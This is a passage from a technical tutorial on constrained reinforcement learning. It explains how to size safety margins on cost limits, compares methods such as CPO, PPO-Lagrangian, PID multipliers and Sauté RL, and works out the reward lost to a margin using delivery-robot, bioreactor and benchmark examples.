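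The difference follows from the update rules. CPO compares the current cost with the limit afresh at every update. With a limit of −1, the gap is at least 1 even if the agent never enters a hazard. A single step can reduce the predicted cost by at most

√(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b),

where b is the gradient of the cost and H is a matrix that measures how far a parameter change moves the policy. When the agent is nearly safe, b is small and no step inside the trust region can close the gap. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. At −1 this probably happens at almost every update. At −0.1 some steps can still close the gap and leave room for reward.

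PPO-Lagrangian maximises R − λ(C − d). The term λd is the same for every policy, so the limit d affects the policy update only through the multiplier λ, which changes by α(Ĉ − d). With a limit of zero, the multiplier already rises whenever the agent incurs any cost and never falls. A negative limit makes it rise somewhat faster, but He and colleagues explain that the penalty at each policy update stays about the same.

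The software can further weaken the effect of lowering the limit. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained driving agents with a library that updates the multiplier with Adam, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. In two runs, the first epoch's cost exceeded the limit by 45 and 150, but the multiplier rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. If the multiplier in *AutoCost* used a similar optimiser, limits of 0 and −1 would have had almost the same effect.

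Tomilin and colleagues found, with limits of 15, 25 and 35, that PPO-Lagrangian responds to limits it can meet. Tetteh and Fleming tried the same limits on a harder task, in which a race car has to follow a walled track with 200 barriers. Their agent was PPO-Lagrangian with an added reward bonus from an image model.

| Limit | Seeds | Cost at the final epoch | Average cost over the last ten epochs |
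|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 3 | 40.7 | 43.8 |
| 35 | 1 | 49.6 | 46.5 |

Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the final-epoch cost by 6.9. If the trend is linear, a limit of about 2 would bring that cost down to 25. The same change reduced the ten-epoch average cost by only 1.3, and at that rate the limit would have to be far below zero.

The sweep is too small to show which figure is closer to the truth. It had only one seed each at limits of 15 and 35. The runs also weren't matched, because the image model scored every frame in the runs at 25 but every fourth frame in the others, and one run at 25 stopped early. None of the agents that Tetteh and Fleming tested for progress completed the first of the track's seven stages, and lower cost on this task largely meant less driving. Still, all five runs finished over their limits, so lowering the limit from 25 to 15 would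 not have been enough to meet the original limit.

### Inflate the cost

A designer can also keep the limit and raise the cost of risky behaviour. Achiam and colleagues call this cost shaping. They expected CPO's approximations to cause violations, so they constrained

C⁺ = C + Δ,

where Δ is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The horizon was 5 steps for a point robot and 20 for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. A small neural network made the prediction, and they retrained it at every iteration.

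The inflated cost creates a margin whose size depends on the agent's behaviour. Suppose each visit to a hazard lasts 5 steps at a cost of 1 per step, and the predicted probabilities over the approach and the visit add up to 3, so each visit counts as 8. A limit of 10 then allows 1.25 visits per episode, with a true cost of 6.25 and a margin of 3.75. If the agent learns an approach that looks less risky and the probabilities add up to only 1, the same limit allows a true cost of 8.3. If hazards appear without warning, there may be almost no margin.

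Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with and without shaping, measured by the true cost. CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. They didn't compare shaping with a lower limit that gave the same average margin, so the ablation shows that the extra caution worked, but not that the prediction was better than a plain margin. Shaping does have an advantage over a lower limit, because it gives the agent a signal before it reaches the hazard, while the original cost is still zero.

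He and colleagues tested a stronger signal of this kind, which assigned a cost to every step that brought the agent closer to the nearest hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but lost reward. PPO-Lagrangian, which had ignored negative limits, did better, ending with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward. The same cost signal may therefore suit one algorithm and be far too strict for another.

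The main method of He and colleagues, AutoCost, searches for the extra cost automatically. A network with only 41 parameters produces the cost, and an evolutionary algorithm improves a population of 50 such networks. Evaluating each network requires training a CPO agent and a PPO-Lagrangian agent, so each generation takes 100 training runs. They ran the search on one navigation task, then used the resulting cost with other tasks, robots and obstacles, and report zero violations with rewards comparable to the baselines. Most projects lack the compute for such a search but may be able to reuse its result.

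An extra signal has this benefit only if it is added to the cost of each step. Tetteh and Fleming instead added an image model's average danger score to the multiplier update, which is equivalent to moving the limit once the multiplier settles. With their settings, the shift was 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), a margin of about 0.001. Even a perfect danger score would act only as a margin here, because averaging it over an epoch discards its timing.

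They tested whether their image model's scores could distinguish frames shortly before a collision from other frames, for horizons of 1 to 40 steps. Every score did worse than chance. This check is worth running before using a predictor to shape the cost, since a predictor that recognises only collisions already under way adds little to the original cost.

### Penalise cost before the limit

In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier rises only after the estimated cost has exceeded the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a penalty that starts earlier. Let s be the estimated slack, d − Ĉ, and let τ be a positive setting. The penalty is

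−(1/τ) log s, as long as s is at least 1/τ²,

and continues as a straight line when the slack is smaller or negative. The slope of this curve plays the role of the multiplier. It equals 1/(τs) on the curved part and τ on the straight part. With τ = 5, the weight on cost is 0.02 when the slack is 10, 0.1 when it is 2, and 1 when it is 0.2.

The policy settles where this weight equals the reward gained per extra unit of budget, which is the multiplier λ* of the original problem. It therefore keeps a slack of

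s = 1/(τλ*).

For the delivery robot, λ* is 0.1. With τ = 5, the robot leaves a slack of 2 and averages a cost of 23. With τ = 20, the slack is 0.5. The penalty acts as a margin that the designer sets indirectly, and this margin is larger where extra budget is worth less. If τ is smaller than λ*, the penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. With τ = 0.05, for example, the robot takes the fast route every time.

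Yang and colleagues used six seeds to compare their method with four others on robots that had to move under a speed limit. The table shows the final costs of their method and TRPO-Lagrangian, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | Preemptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 260 ± 40 | 240 ± 3 |
| Walker2d | 333 | 296 ± 61 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant | 465 | 467 ± 110 | 448 ± 9 |
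| HalfCheetah | 450 | 515 ± 294 | 432 ± 16 |

The new method's cost settled at 94% to 96% of each limit, and it earned the highest reward on all four robots. Its intervals were also much narrower on every robot, which helps a designer because a margin is easier to size when the results vary little between runs. The algorithm also includes a bonus for exploring near the boundary, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues found that larger values of τ gave more reward and more cost, as the formula for the slack predicts.

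Like any other margin, this slack covers an underestimate only up to its own size.

### Limit the worst episodes

A designer can also limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. For an episode cost X and a worst share q, it is

CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / q.

The robot's fast trips cost 50 and its slow ones 10. If it takes the fast route with probability p, the CVaR over the worst fraction q of trips is 10 + 40p/q, provided p is no larger than q. Keeping the CVaR within 25 limits p to at most 0.375q. If q is one half, the robot can take the fast route 18.75% of the time, at an average cost of 17.5. If q is one tenth, it can take the fast route only 3.75% of the time, and the average cost falls to 11.5, a margin of 13.5 on the mean.

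This margin adapts to the policy. A route that always costs 25 has a CVaR of 25 and needs no margin. But a tail limit offers little protection against a steady bias. If a sensor misses 20 units of cost in every episode, the estimated mean and CVaR are both 20 too low.

Tail estimates are also noisy because they rely on few episodes. Each of the race car's training epochs had 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the worst tenth of an epoch would be two episodes. To reduce the noise, a designer can collect more episodes per update or use a larger share, such as the worst quarter.

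*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) used a CVaR limit as a baseline, with a setting of 0.01 that presumably refers to the worst 1% of episodes. The baseline failed on a robot arm that had to reach past an unsafe region. It was fairly competitive on two Safety Gym robots, but a significant number of episodes still exceeded the limit. This is expected even from a perfect optimiser, because the average cost of the worst 1% can be within the limit while some of those episodes exceed it.

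### Put the remaining budget in the state

Sauté RL is a way to make every episode respect the limit. The method adds the remaining budget z to what the policy observes. Without discounting, the rule is

z₀ = d and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ.

While z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z falls below zero, it receives a fixed penalty at every step instead. The state and the reward now encode the constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty the best policy satisfies the limit with probability 1, provided that some policy can. Real implementations need a finite penalty. In their tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of over-limit episodes, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because of numerical problems.

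The tests ran 100 episodes for each of five seeds on most tasks. On a pendulum task, the Sauté agents stayed within the limit in every episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian agents exceeded it in some. On a double pendulum, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by favouring reward from some starting positions and safety from others. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes exceeded the limit. Most Sauté episodes there earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but a few very cautious ones lowered the average.

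The policy needs the remaining budget as an input. When Sootla and colleagues removed this input on the double pendulum but kept the penalty, the agent used much less of its budget and got less reward. It had no measure of how much budget it had used, so it kept a margin in every episode.

A designer can also change the margin without retraining by changing the starting value of z. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, then tested them at fixed budgets. These policies stayed within the limits more reliably than policies trained only at 60 and tested at 40 and 80. If the limit is 25, the designer can keep a margin of 3 by starting each episode at z = 22. If the sensor misses a fifth of the cost, starting at z = 20 corrects for it, because a recorded cost of 20 is a true cost of 25.

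The method requires the system to measure its cost during operation, as the robot does when it replans its monthly budget. It also adds one state variable per constraint, may need more training data than a Lagrangian method, and doesn't prevent violations during training.

### When the multiplier swings

The tracking error often comes from the multiplier. Suppose the cost estimates are exact, the limit is 25, the current cost is 30 and the multiplier is at its correct value. At each update, the multiplier changes by 0.01 times the excess cost, and the cost falls by 4 for every unit by which the multiplier is too high. The multiplier rises while the cost is above 25, so it is at its highest when the cost reaches 25, and the cost keeps falling to 20. In this simple model, the cost swings between 20 and 30 forever, completing a cycle every 31 updates.

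The policy from the last update might have any cost in that range, so a designer who deploys it needs a margin of 5 for the swing alone. Unlike an underestimate, this error is visible in the training log. It also averages out over many updates, but that doesn't help if only one policy is deployed.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) describes the remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, which is to update the multiplier with a PID controller. The ordinary multiplier adds up past errors, which control engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a term proportional to the current error and a term for how fast the error is changing. In the example, adding 0.1 times the current excess to the multiplier brings the cost back to 25 within about five updates. The cost dips to about 24.6 and then settles.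 The margin needed for the swing falls from 5 to almost nothing, but the margin needed for an underestimate doesn't change, because the controller acts on the estimated cost, not the true cost.

Besides oscillating steadily, the cost can spike when the agent learns a new behaviour. In their four-legged circle task, Achiam and colleagues ran a Lagrangian method that roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the agent learned to run. Running needed a much larger multiplier, and the cost spiked before the multiplier had risen enough. CPO calculates its multipliers from scratch at every update, so it doesn't have this lag.

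Tetteh and Fleming's race car shows how much such settings can matter. All the agents in this table had a limit of 25 and no image-model bonus. The costs are training averages with standard deviations across seeds.

| Algorithm | Seeds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, 10 passes over each batch of data | 3 | 55.8 ± 35.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, 40 passes | 2 | 20.9 ± 5.5 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier, 40 passes | 3 | 22.8 ± 6.7 |
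| CPO | 3 | 36.1 ± 16.4 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 27.6 ± 10.2 |

The two PPO-Lagrangian set-ups also differed in their seeds and starting multipliers, so the number of passes may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is 35 units, while lowering the limit by 10 in the earlier sweep reduced the cost by at most 9. The PID controller did no better than the well-tuned ordinary multiplier. Its average cost in fresh test episodes was 23.2, but two of its three policies were over 25, so it still needed a margin for the variation between seeds.

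In the *Sauté RL* experiments, Sootla and colleagues also found that PID control made training more stable, but the final policies performed much like those of TRPO-Lagrangian. It is most useful when the estimated cost swings widely during training. If the estimated cost already stays at the limit, PID control has little to correct.

### Change the limit during training

Some methods set a different limit at each stage of training. In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) start with a loose limit because, they argue, a strict one early in training stops an agent from finding good routes, such as a direct path that it could later adjust to avoid obstacles. Their version of CPO adds to the budget when an update moves the policy away from risky actions in episodes that have already overspent, and reduces the budget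 when an update moves the policy towards them. A factor that falls from nearly 1 to 0 removes this adjustment over training.

In the drone task, the agent's reward and cost early in training were close to those of an agent without a cost limit, and its cost then fell towards the limit. The method earned more reward than most of the baselines on four tasks. Its final costs were at or very close to the limit, but slightly higher than those of plain CPO in the two tasks used to test its parts separately.

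Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, begins with a strict budget and raises it step by step to the target. It raises the budget when the cost is well below the current budget and lowers it when the cost is well above. Sootla and colleagues had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training. Their experiments suggest that the schedule makes training safer and can also make it more stable.

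Whether to start with a loose or a strict cost limit depends mainly on where training takes place. In a simulator, early violations do no damage, and a loose start may find a better policy. On a real machine, a strict start is safer. If training stops too soon, a policy trained from a loose start is likely to exceed the final limit, because it approaches that limit from above, whereas a strict start leaves some of the budget unused. A designer who starts with a loose limit should therefore train for some time at the final limit before measuring anything.

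### Choose the remedy

A designer can find out which of these methods a system needs by training it at two or three limits, such as 25, 20 and 15. The runs should share every other setting and use the same seeds, at least five if the budget allows. For each limit, the designer records the estimated cost, averaged over the last ten epochs or so, and the true cost on fresh episodes. These are three patterns that might appear:

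| Estimated cost at limits 25, 20, 15 | True cost at the same limits | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 20, 15 | 28, 23, 18 | Lower the limit to 22 |
| 31, 28, 26 | 31, 28, 26 | Improve the multiplier update |
| 25, 20, 15 | 33, 31, 29 | Improve the cost signal |

In the first row, the estimate is 3 too low at every limit, so a margin of 3 is enough. The designer should still train again with a limit of 22 to confirm this.

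In the second row, the estimates are accurate but training misses its target. A lower limit would help a little, but a longer run, faster multiplier updates or PID control would address the cause. The training curve usually shows which one to try. Regular swings suggest PID control, while a multiplier that is still rising at the end suggests faster updates or a longer run. If the cost stays above the limit while the multiplier keeps growing, the limit may be impossible to meet, and the designer should check the cost of the safest policy.

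In the third row, the optimiser lowers the estimated cost as it should, but the true cost falls by only 0.4 for each unit taken off the limit, so the limit would have to fall to 5. The agent is probably shifting towards behaviour that the cost signal misses. Cost shaping, a better critic or another sensor could help. Sometimes a single setting is at fault. Achiam and colleagues found that in their more complex robots, the usual way of averaging cost advantages over future steps greatly overestimated the cost gradient, which caused CPO to take unsafe steps. They fixed this by giving less weight to later steps.

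The race car sweep looks most like the second row. Training cost was about 19 over the limit of 25 during the last ten epochs and barely moved when the limit changed. In a nearly identical set of runs, the multiplier rose from 0.001 to an average of 1.26 by the end. It moved by less than 0.05 per epoch, so it must have risen in more than half of the 50 epochs, and it may still have been too low. With so few seeds this is only a guess, but raising the multiplier faster would be a better next experiment than a limit of 5.

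If several errors are present, it makes sense to fix the multiplier first, because its swings make the other measurements unreliable. The designer can then improve the cost signal and lower the cost limit to cover any remaining error.

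## Work out what the margin costs in reward

A margin lowers reward because it sets aside budget that the policy could have used for more rewarding behaviour. For the delivery robot, each unit of budget adds 0.1 to the reward. If its cost estimate is exact, a margin of 3 lowers its reward from 7.5 to 7.2. If the estimate for the trained policy is 3 too low, the same margin brings the true cost to 25, and the robot still gets 7.5. The reward lost to a margin therefore depends on how much reward the last units of budget add, and on how much of the margin only corrects an error in the cost estimate.

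### The multiplier is a price

V(d) is the highest expected reward a policy can earn when its expected cost is limited to d. V is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. To see why, suppose a coin toss before each episode chooses between the best policies for limits of 20 and 30. The average cost is at most 25 and the average reward is halfway between V(20) and V(30), so V(25) is at least that high.

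The slope of V is the Lagrange multiplier. With the optimal multiplier λ(d) for a limit of d, every policy satisfies R(π) ≤ V(d) + λ(d)(C(π) − d), as the derivation of complementary slackness showed. Apply this to the best policy for the tightened limit, which costs at most d − m, and it gives V(d − m) ≤ V(d) − mλ(d). Starting from the tightened limit instead gives V(d) ≤ V(d − m) + mλ(d − m). Together,

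m × λ(d) ≤ V(d) − V(d − m) ≤ m × λ(d − m).

Tightening the cost limit by a margin m lowers the optimal reward by at least m times the optimal Lagrange multiplier at the original limit, and by at most m times the multiplier at the tightened limit.

For the robot with two routes, the price is 0.1 at every limit between 10 and 50, so the bounds coincide. Suppose we add a middle route that earns 9 and costs 25. With a limit of 30, the robot mostly takes the middle route and sometimes the fast one, and earns 9.2. The price is 0.04, because moving a trip from the middle route to the fast one adds 1 of reward and 25 of cost. A margin of 10 lowers the limit to 20, so the robot mixes the middle and slow routes. The price there is 0.2, and the reward falls to 8. The loss is 1.2, between the bounds of 0.4 and 2. Multiplying the margin by the price at the original limit gives 0.4, a third of the actual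 loss.

The update rule in FOCOPS uses the multiplier as this kind of exchange rate. Zhang and colleagues show that the best update multiplies the old probability of each action by

exp((A − νA_C) / τ)

and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A is the action's reward advantage, A_C is its cost advantage, ν is the multiplier and τ is a temperature that controls how far the policy moves. The robot's fast route earns 4 more than the slow one and costs 40 more, so at ν = 0.1 the two routes have the same exponent and the policy stays where it is. At a higher ν the robot shifts towards the slow route.

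A multiplier in a training log can misstate the reward lost per unit reduction in cost, because many programs rescale rewards. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1 during training. If a program does this and leaves costs alone, a logged multiplier of 0.02 means a loss of 0.2 in the original reward units. FOCOPS also caps its multiplier, and a multiplier at its cap may understate the loss. It is more reliable to train at two limits and divide the difference in reward by the difference in measured cost.

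### What the safest policy tells you about the price

As the proof by Vaswani and colleagues showed, the Slater constant ζ, the slack of the safest policy, puts a ceiling on the price. If the safest policy earns R_safe, then

λ(d) ≤ (V(d) − R_safe) / ζ.

For the robot, this ceiling is (7.5 − 6) / 15 = 0.1, which happens to equal the reward actually lost per unit of margin. Suppose instead that the safest route had a cost of 24 and still earned 6, while the best reward within the limit stayed at 7.5. The ceiling would be 1.5, and a margin of 0.5 could reduce reward by as much as a margin of 7.5 does now.

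The Slater constant also limits the loss from a whole margin. For any m up to ζ,

V(d) − V(d − m) ≤ (m / ζ) × (V(d) − R_safe).

A margin that takes up a fifth of the slack therefore loses at most a fifth of the reward gap between the best policy and the safest one. The proof uses a mixture that chooses a policy before each episode, running the safest with probability m/ζ and the best otherwise. The mixture's average cost is d − m.

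This recipe also works for neural networks, because it runs one policy for each whole episode and doesn't need a single network to represent the mixture. Suppose a trained policy uses its whole budget of 25 and earns a reward of 100, and a cautious policy costs 5 and earns 60. Running the cautious policy in 15% of episodes lowers the average cost to 22 and the average reward to 94. If retraining at a limit of 22 gives a reward of 85, the designer should keep the two old policies or train for longer. The recipe is unsuitable where the cost of individual episodes matters, since the riskier policy still runs in 85% of them.

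A large multiplier also slows down training. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues needs an upper bound on the multiplier before it starts, and the number of iterations in their guarantee grows roughly with the square of that bound. A margin that uses up most of the slack can therefore increase computation as well as reduce reward.

### Don't compare with a policy that breaks the limit

In the earlier example, the operator believes the fast route has a cost of 40 when its true cost is 50. Without a margin, the robot earns a reward of 8 at a true cost of 30, which exceeds the limit of 25. With a margin of 5, it earns 7.33 at a true cost of 23.3. The margin seems to reduce reward by 0.67, but the best reward within the limit is 7.5, so the actual loss is 0.17. This is the true slack of 1.7 times the 0.1 reward gained per unit of cost.

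The operator would get the same wrong answer from the training log. Under the mistaken cost, a fast trip adds 4 to reward and 30 to cost, so the multiplier is 0.133 instead of 0.1. Multiplying it by the margin of 5 gives the apparent loss of 0.67.

In the two bioreactor studies in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, the back-offs reduced the final concentration of the product.

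| Study | Product without back-offs | Product with back-offs | Loss | Runs within the limits, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 0.167 | 0.163 | 2.4% | 51% and 100% |
| Model learned from eight batches | 0.171 | 0.153 | 10.5% | 24% and 97% |

Petsagkourakis and colleagues say the policy with back-offs yielded less in the first study because the policy without them could violate the limits. The target was for 99% of runs to stay within the limits, so a policy that does so in only half of its runs is not a fair benchmark. A better one would be the highest-yielding policy that just meets the target. Its yield is unknown but probably lies between the two figures in each row, so the percentages are best read as upper estimates of the yield lost to the back-offs.

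One would expect a larger loss in the second study because its model is less certain, and more uncertainty calls for larger back-offs. But the studies also used different simulators, violation penalties and targets, so the gap between 2.4% and 10.5% doesn't measure how much knowing the equations reduces the loss.

### Reward curves from benchmarks

Two benchmark studies trained PPO-Lagrangian with several cost budgets. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six first-person tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom. At the easiest level, the agent kept to each budget and earned less reward under tighter ones, though in some tasks the reward changed out of proportion to the budget. In CRAX, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than raising it to 35 gained. Concavity predicts this pattern, so the reward gained by loosening a budget is a poor guide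 to the reward lost by tightening it.

Neither benchmark gives figures for these curves, but HASARD also tests agents trained on the ordinary reward minus a fixed weight times the cost, with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. In theory, each weight should select the point where the slope of V equals that weight, so raising the weight traces out V. The table shows the reward lost per unit of cost removed, calculated from the published averages for four of the six tasks.

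| Task | Weight 0.1 to 0.5 | Weight 0.5 to 1 | Weight 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanic Venture (collect items near lava) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Remedy Rush (collect health items, avoid poison) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Collateral Damage (hit targets, spare bystanders) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Detonator's Dilemma (explode barrels, spare bystanders) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

In the first two tasks, the reward lost per unit of cost removed rises as the cost falls, as it should. In the last two it is roughly flat. All twelve figures are higher than theory allows, though. Between penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the loss should be between 0.1 and 0.5 per unit of cost. In Remedy Rush, the agent trained with a weight of 1 earned 18.3 at a cost of 6.0, which is 12.3 after the penalty. The agent trained with a weight of 0.1 earned 94.9 at a cost of 50.5, which would have scored 44.4 under the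 same penalty. Unless the training code rescaled reward and cost differently, the heavier penalty made the agent miss a much better policy. Much of the reward these agents lost was probably due to a failure to learn rather than to the safety requirement.

Human players have earned more reward than a constrained agent at a lower cost. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone without overloading itself, people averaged a reward of 18.6 at a cost of 42.8. The best constrained agent on that task earned 9.0 at a cost of 49.8. People also did better than this agent on both reward and cost in Detonator's Dilemma.

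This kind of loss can be large. In a version of HASARD with no tolerance for violations, exceeding the limit ends the episode or wipes out the agent's progress, and PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes being punished so heavily that the agent stops exploring. In the sixth task, climbing down a cave without falling, the agent earned 194, compared with 147 under the ordinary budget. A stricter limit alone can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain must come from how the agent learned or from the changed rules.

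CRAX's final results let us directly compare the reward lost to a margin with the effect of the algorithm. In the easiest circle task, a point robot earns reward for orbiting a centre and incurs cost when it leaves a bounded area.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 127.0 | 45.0 |
| CRPO, which alternates between reward and cost updates | 114.5 | 24.7 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty on cost | 103.8 | 11.9 |
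| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.9 | 25.3 |

Reward rises by 0.62 per unit of cost between the first two rows, and by 0.84 between the next two. Mixing episodes from the CRPO policy and the fixed-penalty policy would therefore provide a margin of 5 and lower reward by about 4. Using PPO-Lagrangian instead of CRPO lowers reward by about 25 and provides no margin.

A single training setting can affect reward even more. In a task where the robot pushes a block to a goal, lowering PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. The clipping parameter is not a safety setting; it limits how far one update can change the policy.

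These effects can also hide the reward lost to the margin. Even with ten seeds, the 95% confidence interval in CRAX was about ±5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and about ±30% on the hardest. Most such comparisons would not detect a 3% loss in reward.

### The case against slack

Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as a mistake to correct. If the best policy uses the whole budget, an algorithm that stops short of the limit earns less reward than it could. Existing methods can reach the limit, but their updates have no separate correction that steers a safe policy towards it. When the policy is under budget, a Lagrange multiplier falls, which encourages the policy to use more of the budget. Once the multiplier reaches zero it can't fall further, so unused budget no longer affects the update.

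Their boundary-seeking update has two parts. One takes the reward gradient g_r and removes the component along the cost gradient g_c, so the policy gains reward without changing its cost, at least for small steps. The other pushes the cost towards the limit from either side, with a force proportional to the estimated gap δ̂ = Ĉ − d. Added together, the parts equal g_r − λₜg_c, where

λₜ = ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖² + ηδ̂ / (‖g_c‖ + ε).

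Here η sets the strength of the push and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For the robot, whose gradients are 4 and 40, the first term is 160 / 1,600 = 0.1, the reward gained per extra unit of cost. The second term adjusts this value for the gap between the cost and the limit. If the robot always goes slowly, the gap is −15, and with η = 1 the weight is 0.1 − 0.375 = −0.275. Because the weight is negative, the update pushes the robot toward higher cost. When the cost reaches the limit, the second term vanishes and the weight returns to 0.1.

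They prove that, with exact gradients and an exact gap, the cost converges to the limit if the cost gradient never vanishes. In the Safety-Gymnasium comparison with CRPO and ESPO described earlier, a version built on PPO kept its cost near the limit and earned the most reward. This evidence is thin, since it covers one task and the results are shown only as curves, but it is consistent with the theorem.

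I accept the diagnosis but object to the remedy for two reasons. First, the update relies on the estimated cost. If the estimate for the robot's fast route is 40, which is too low, the algorithm brings the estimated cost down to the limit of 25 while the true cost is 30, and it does so more reliably than a cautious algorithm that might have stopped at 22. Second, Fan and colleagues measure success by the distance between cost and limit, so a policy 2 units over the limit scores the same as one 2 units under.

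The update also pushes the cost up to the limit when this adds no reward. If the robot has the third route from the earlier example, which earns 10 and costs 20, the update would still raise the cost to 25 by mixing in fast trips. The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees a point on the limit but guarantees that the point is optimal only under an extra condition. A designer should therefore check that the limit binds before using such a method.

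Neither objection applies to combining a margin with a boundary-seeking algorithm. If the designer gives that algorithm a limit of 22, the estimated cost ends up close to 22, with a deliberate margin of 3. A cautious algorithm adds an unknown amount of accidental slack to the margin, and both reduce reward.

### Pay with data or steadier behaviour instead

Better information lets a designer use a smaller margin. For sampling noise, the margin is zσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of an episode's cost, n is the number of test episodes and z is 1.64 for 95% confidence. Multiplying by the price gives the reward lost per episode. If the trained policy will run N times and each test episode costs k in reward, the total expense is

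Nλzσ/√n + kn,

which is smallest at n = (Nλzσ / 2k)^(2/3). For the robot, take σ = 20, λ = 0.1, k = 1 and N = 10,000. With 100 test trips, the margin is 3.3 and the total expense is about 3,380. The best number is about 650 test trips, which brings the margin down to 1.3 and the expense to about 1,940. With 10,000 test trips, the testing alone would cost far more than it saves.

More trips don't reduce a bias. If the robot's sensor misses 5 units of cost per trip, and the operator doesn't know the size of the bias and has to assume the worst, fixing the sensor gains 0.5 of reward per trip over keeping a margin of 5. If the operator knows the bias exactly, correcting the estimate loses no reward.

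Process engineers often reduce variation before moving the target closer to the limit. Suppose a reactor has to stay below 100 °C and its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A target three standard deviations below the limit is 94 °C. If better control halves the standard deviation, the target can rise to 97 °C. The steadier temperature may bring little profit by itself. Most of the gain comes from raising the target, so a plant that improves its control but stays at 94 °C misses most of it.

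The robot can do the same with a simple change. It needed a margin of 3 on its monthly average cost only because it chose its route at random, and that margin lowered its reward to 7.2. If it instead follows a rota with exactly 37 fast trips a month, its average cost is always 24.8 and its reward is 7.48. This recovers almost all of the lost reward without any new data.

Independent errors also tend to cancel, so a worst-case margin wastes reward. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies optimisation problems whose coefficients are uncertain within known ranges. The designer chooses how many coefficients, Γ, may take their worst values at once, rather than assuming that all of them do. If n uncertain coefficients vary independently and symmetrically, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

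Suppose the robot's 100 monthly trips go to 100 different addresses. The estimated cost of each fast route is 50, and each estimate may be wrong by up to 10 in either direction.

| Protection | Fast trips allowed | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 7.48 |
| At most 5% chance of exceeding the monthly budget | 33 | 7.32 |
| Every estimate wrong by 10 at once | 30 | 7.20 |

With 33 fast trips, a margin for 14 full-size errors is enough for the 5% guarantee, so the plan doesn't have to allow for 33. But if one faulty sensor causes all the errors, they won't cancel out, and the robot needs the margin in the last row.

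Better training can also make up for reward lost to a margin. In HASARD, agents that trained on the easier levels first earned a reward of 15.3 on the hardest level of Collateral Damage, compared with 11.5 for agents that trained only on that level, with the same number of steps and almost the same cost.

### Weigh violations against lost reward

If a designer can put a value on exceeding the limit, the size of the margin follows from the price. Suppose that each unit of true cost above the limit does harm worth h in reward, and that the underestimate u is uncertain but doesn't depend on the policy. One more unit of margin loses λ in reward. It prevents h of harm, but only if the policy would otherwise have exceeded the limit. The best margin is therefore the one at which

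Pr(u > m) = λ / h.

The simulator in the earlier example underestimates the cost by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. We assume the error is normally distributed. Each unit of margin reduces the robot's reward by 0.1.

| Harm per unit over the limit | Accepted chance of a violation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.7 |

The table also shows how much harm a given confidence level implies. Choosing 95% confidence means treating a unit over the limit as 20 times as bad as a unit of unused budget. If that seems far too high or too low, the confidence level is wrong. Raising the harm fiftyfold less than doubles the margin, so a rough estimate of the harm is often good enough. The margin will grow faster if the errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution.

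If breaking a limit does harm however small the excess, the designer can compare whole policies. Suppose a bioreactor batch loses a share s of its value if it breaks a limit at any point. In the study with known equations, the back-offs are worth using if 0.167 × (1 − 0.49s) is less than 0.163, which is true once s exceeds about 5%. With the learned model, the threshold is about 14%. A run counts as a failure however slightly it exceeds a limit, and a slight excess might do little damage to the product. But if a customer rejects any batch that breaks the specification, s is 100%, and without back-offs only half the batches could be sold in the study with known equations and only a quarter with the learned model.

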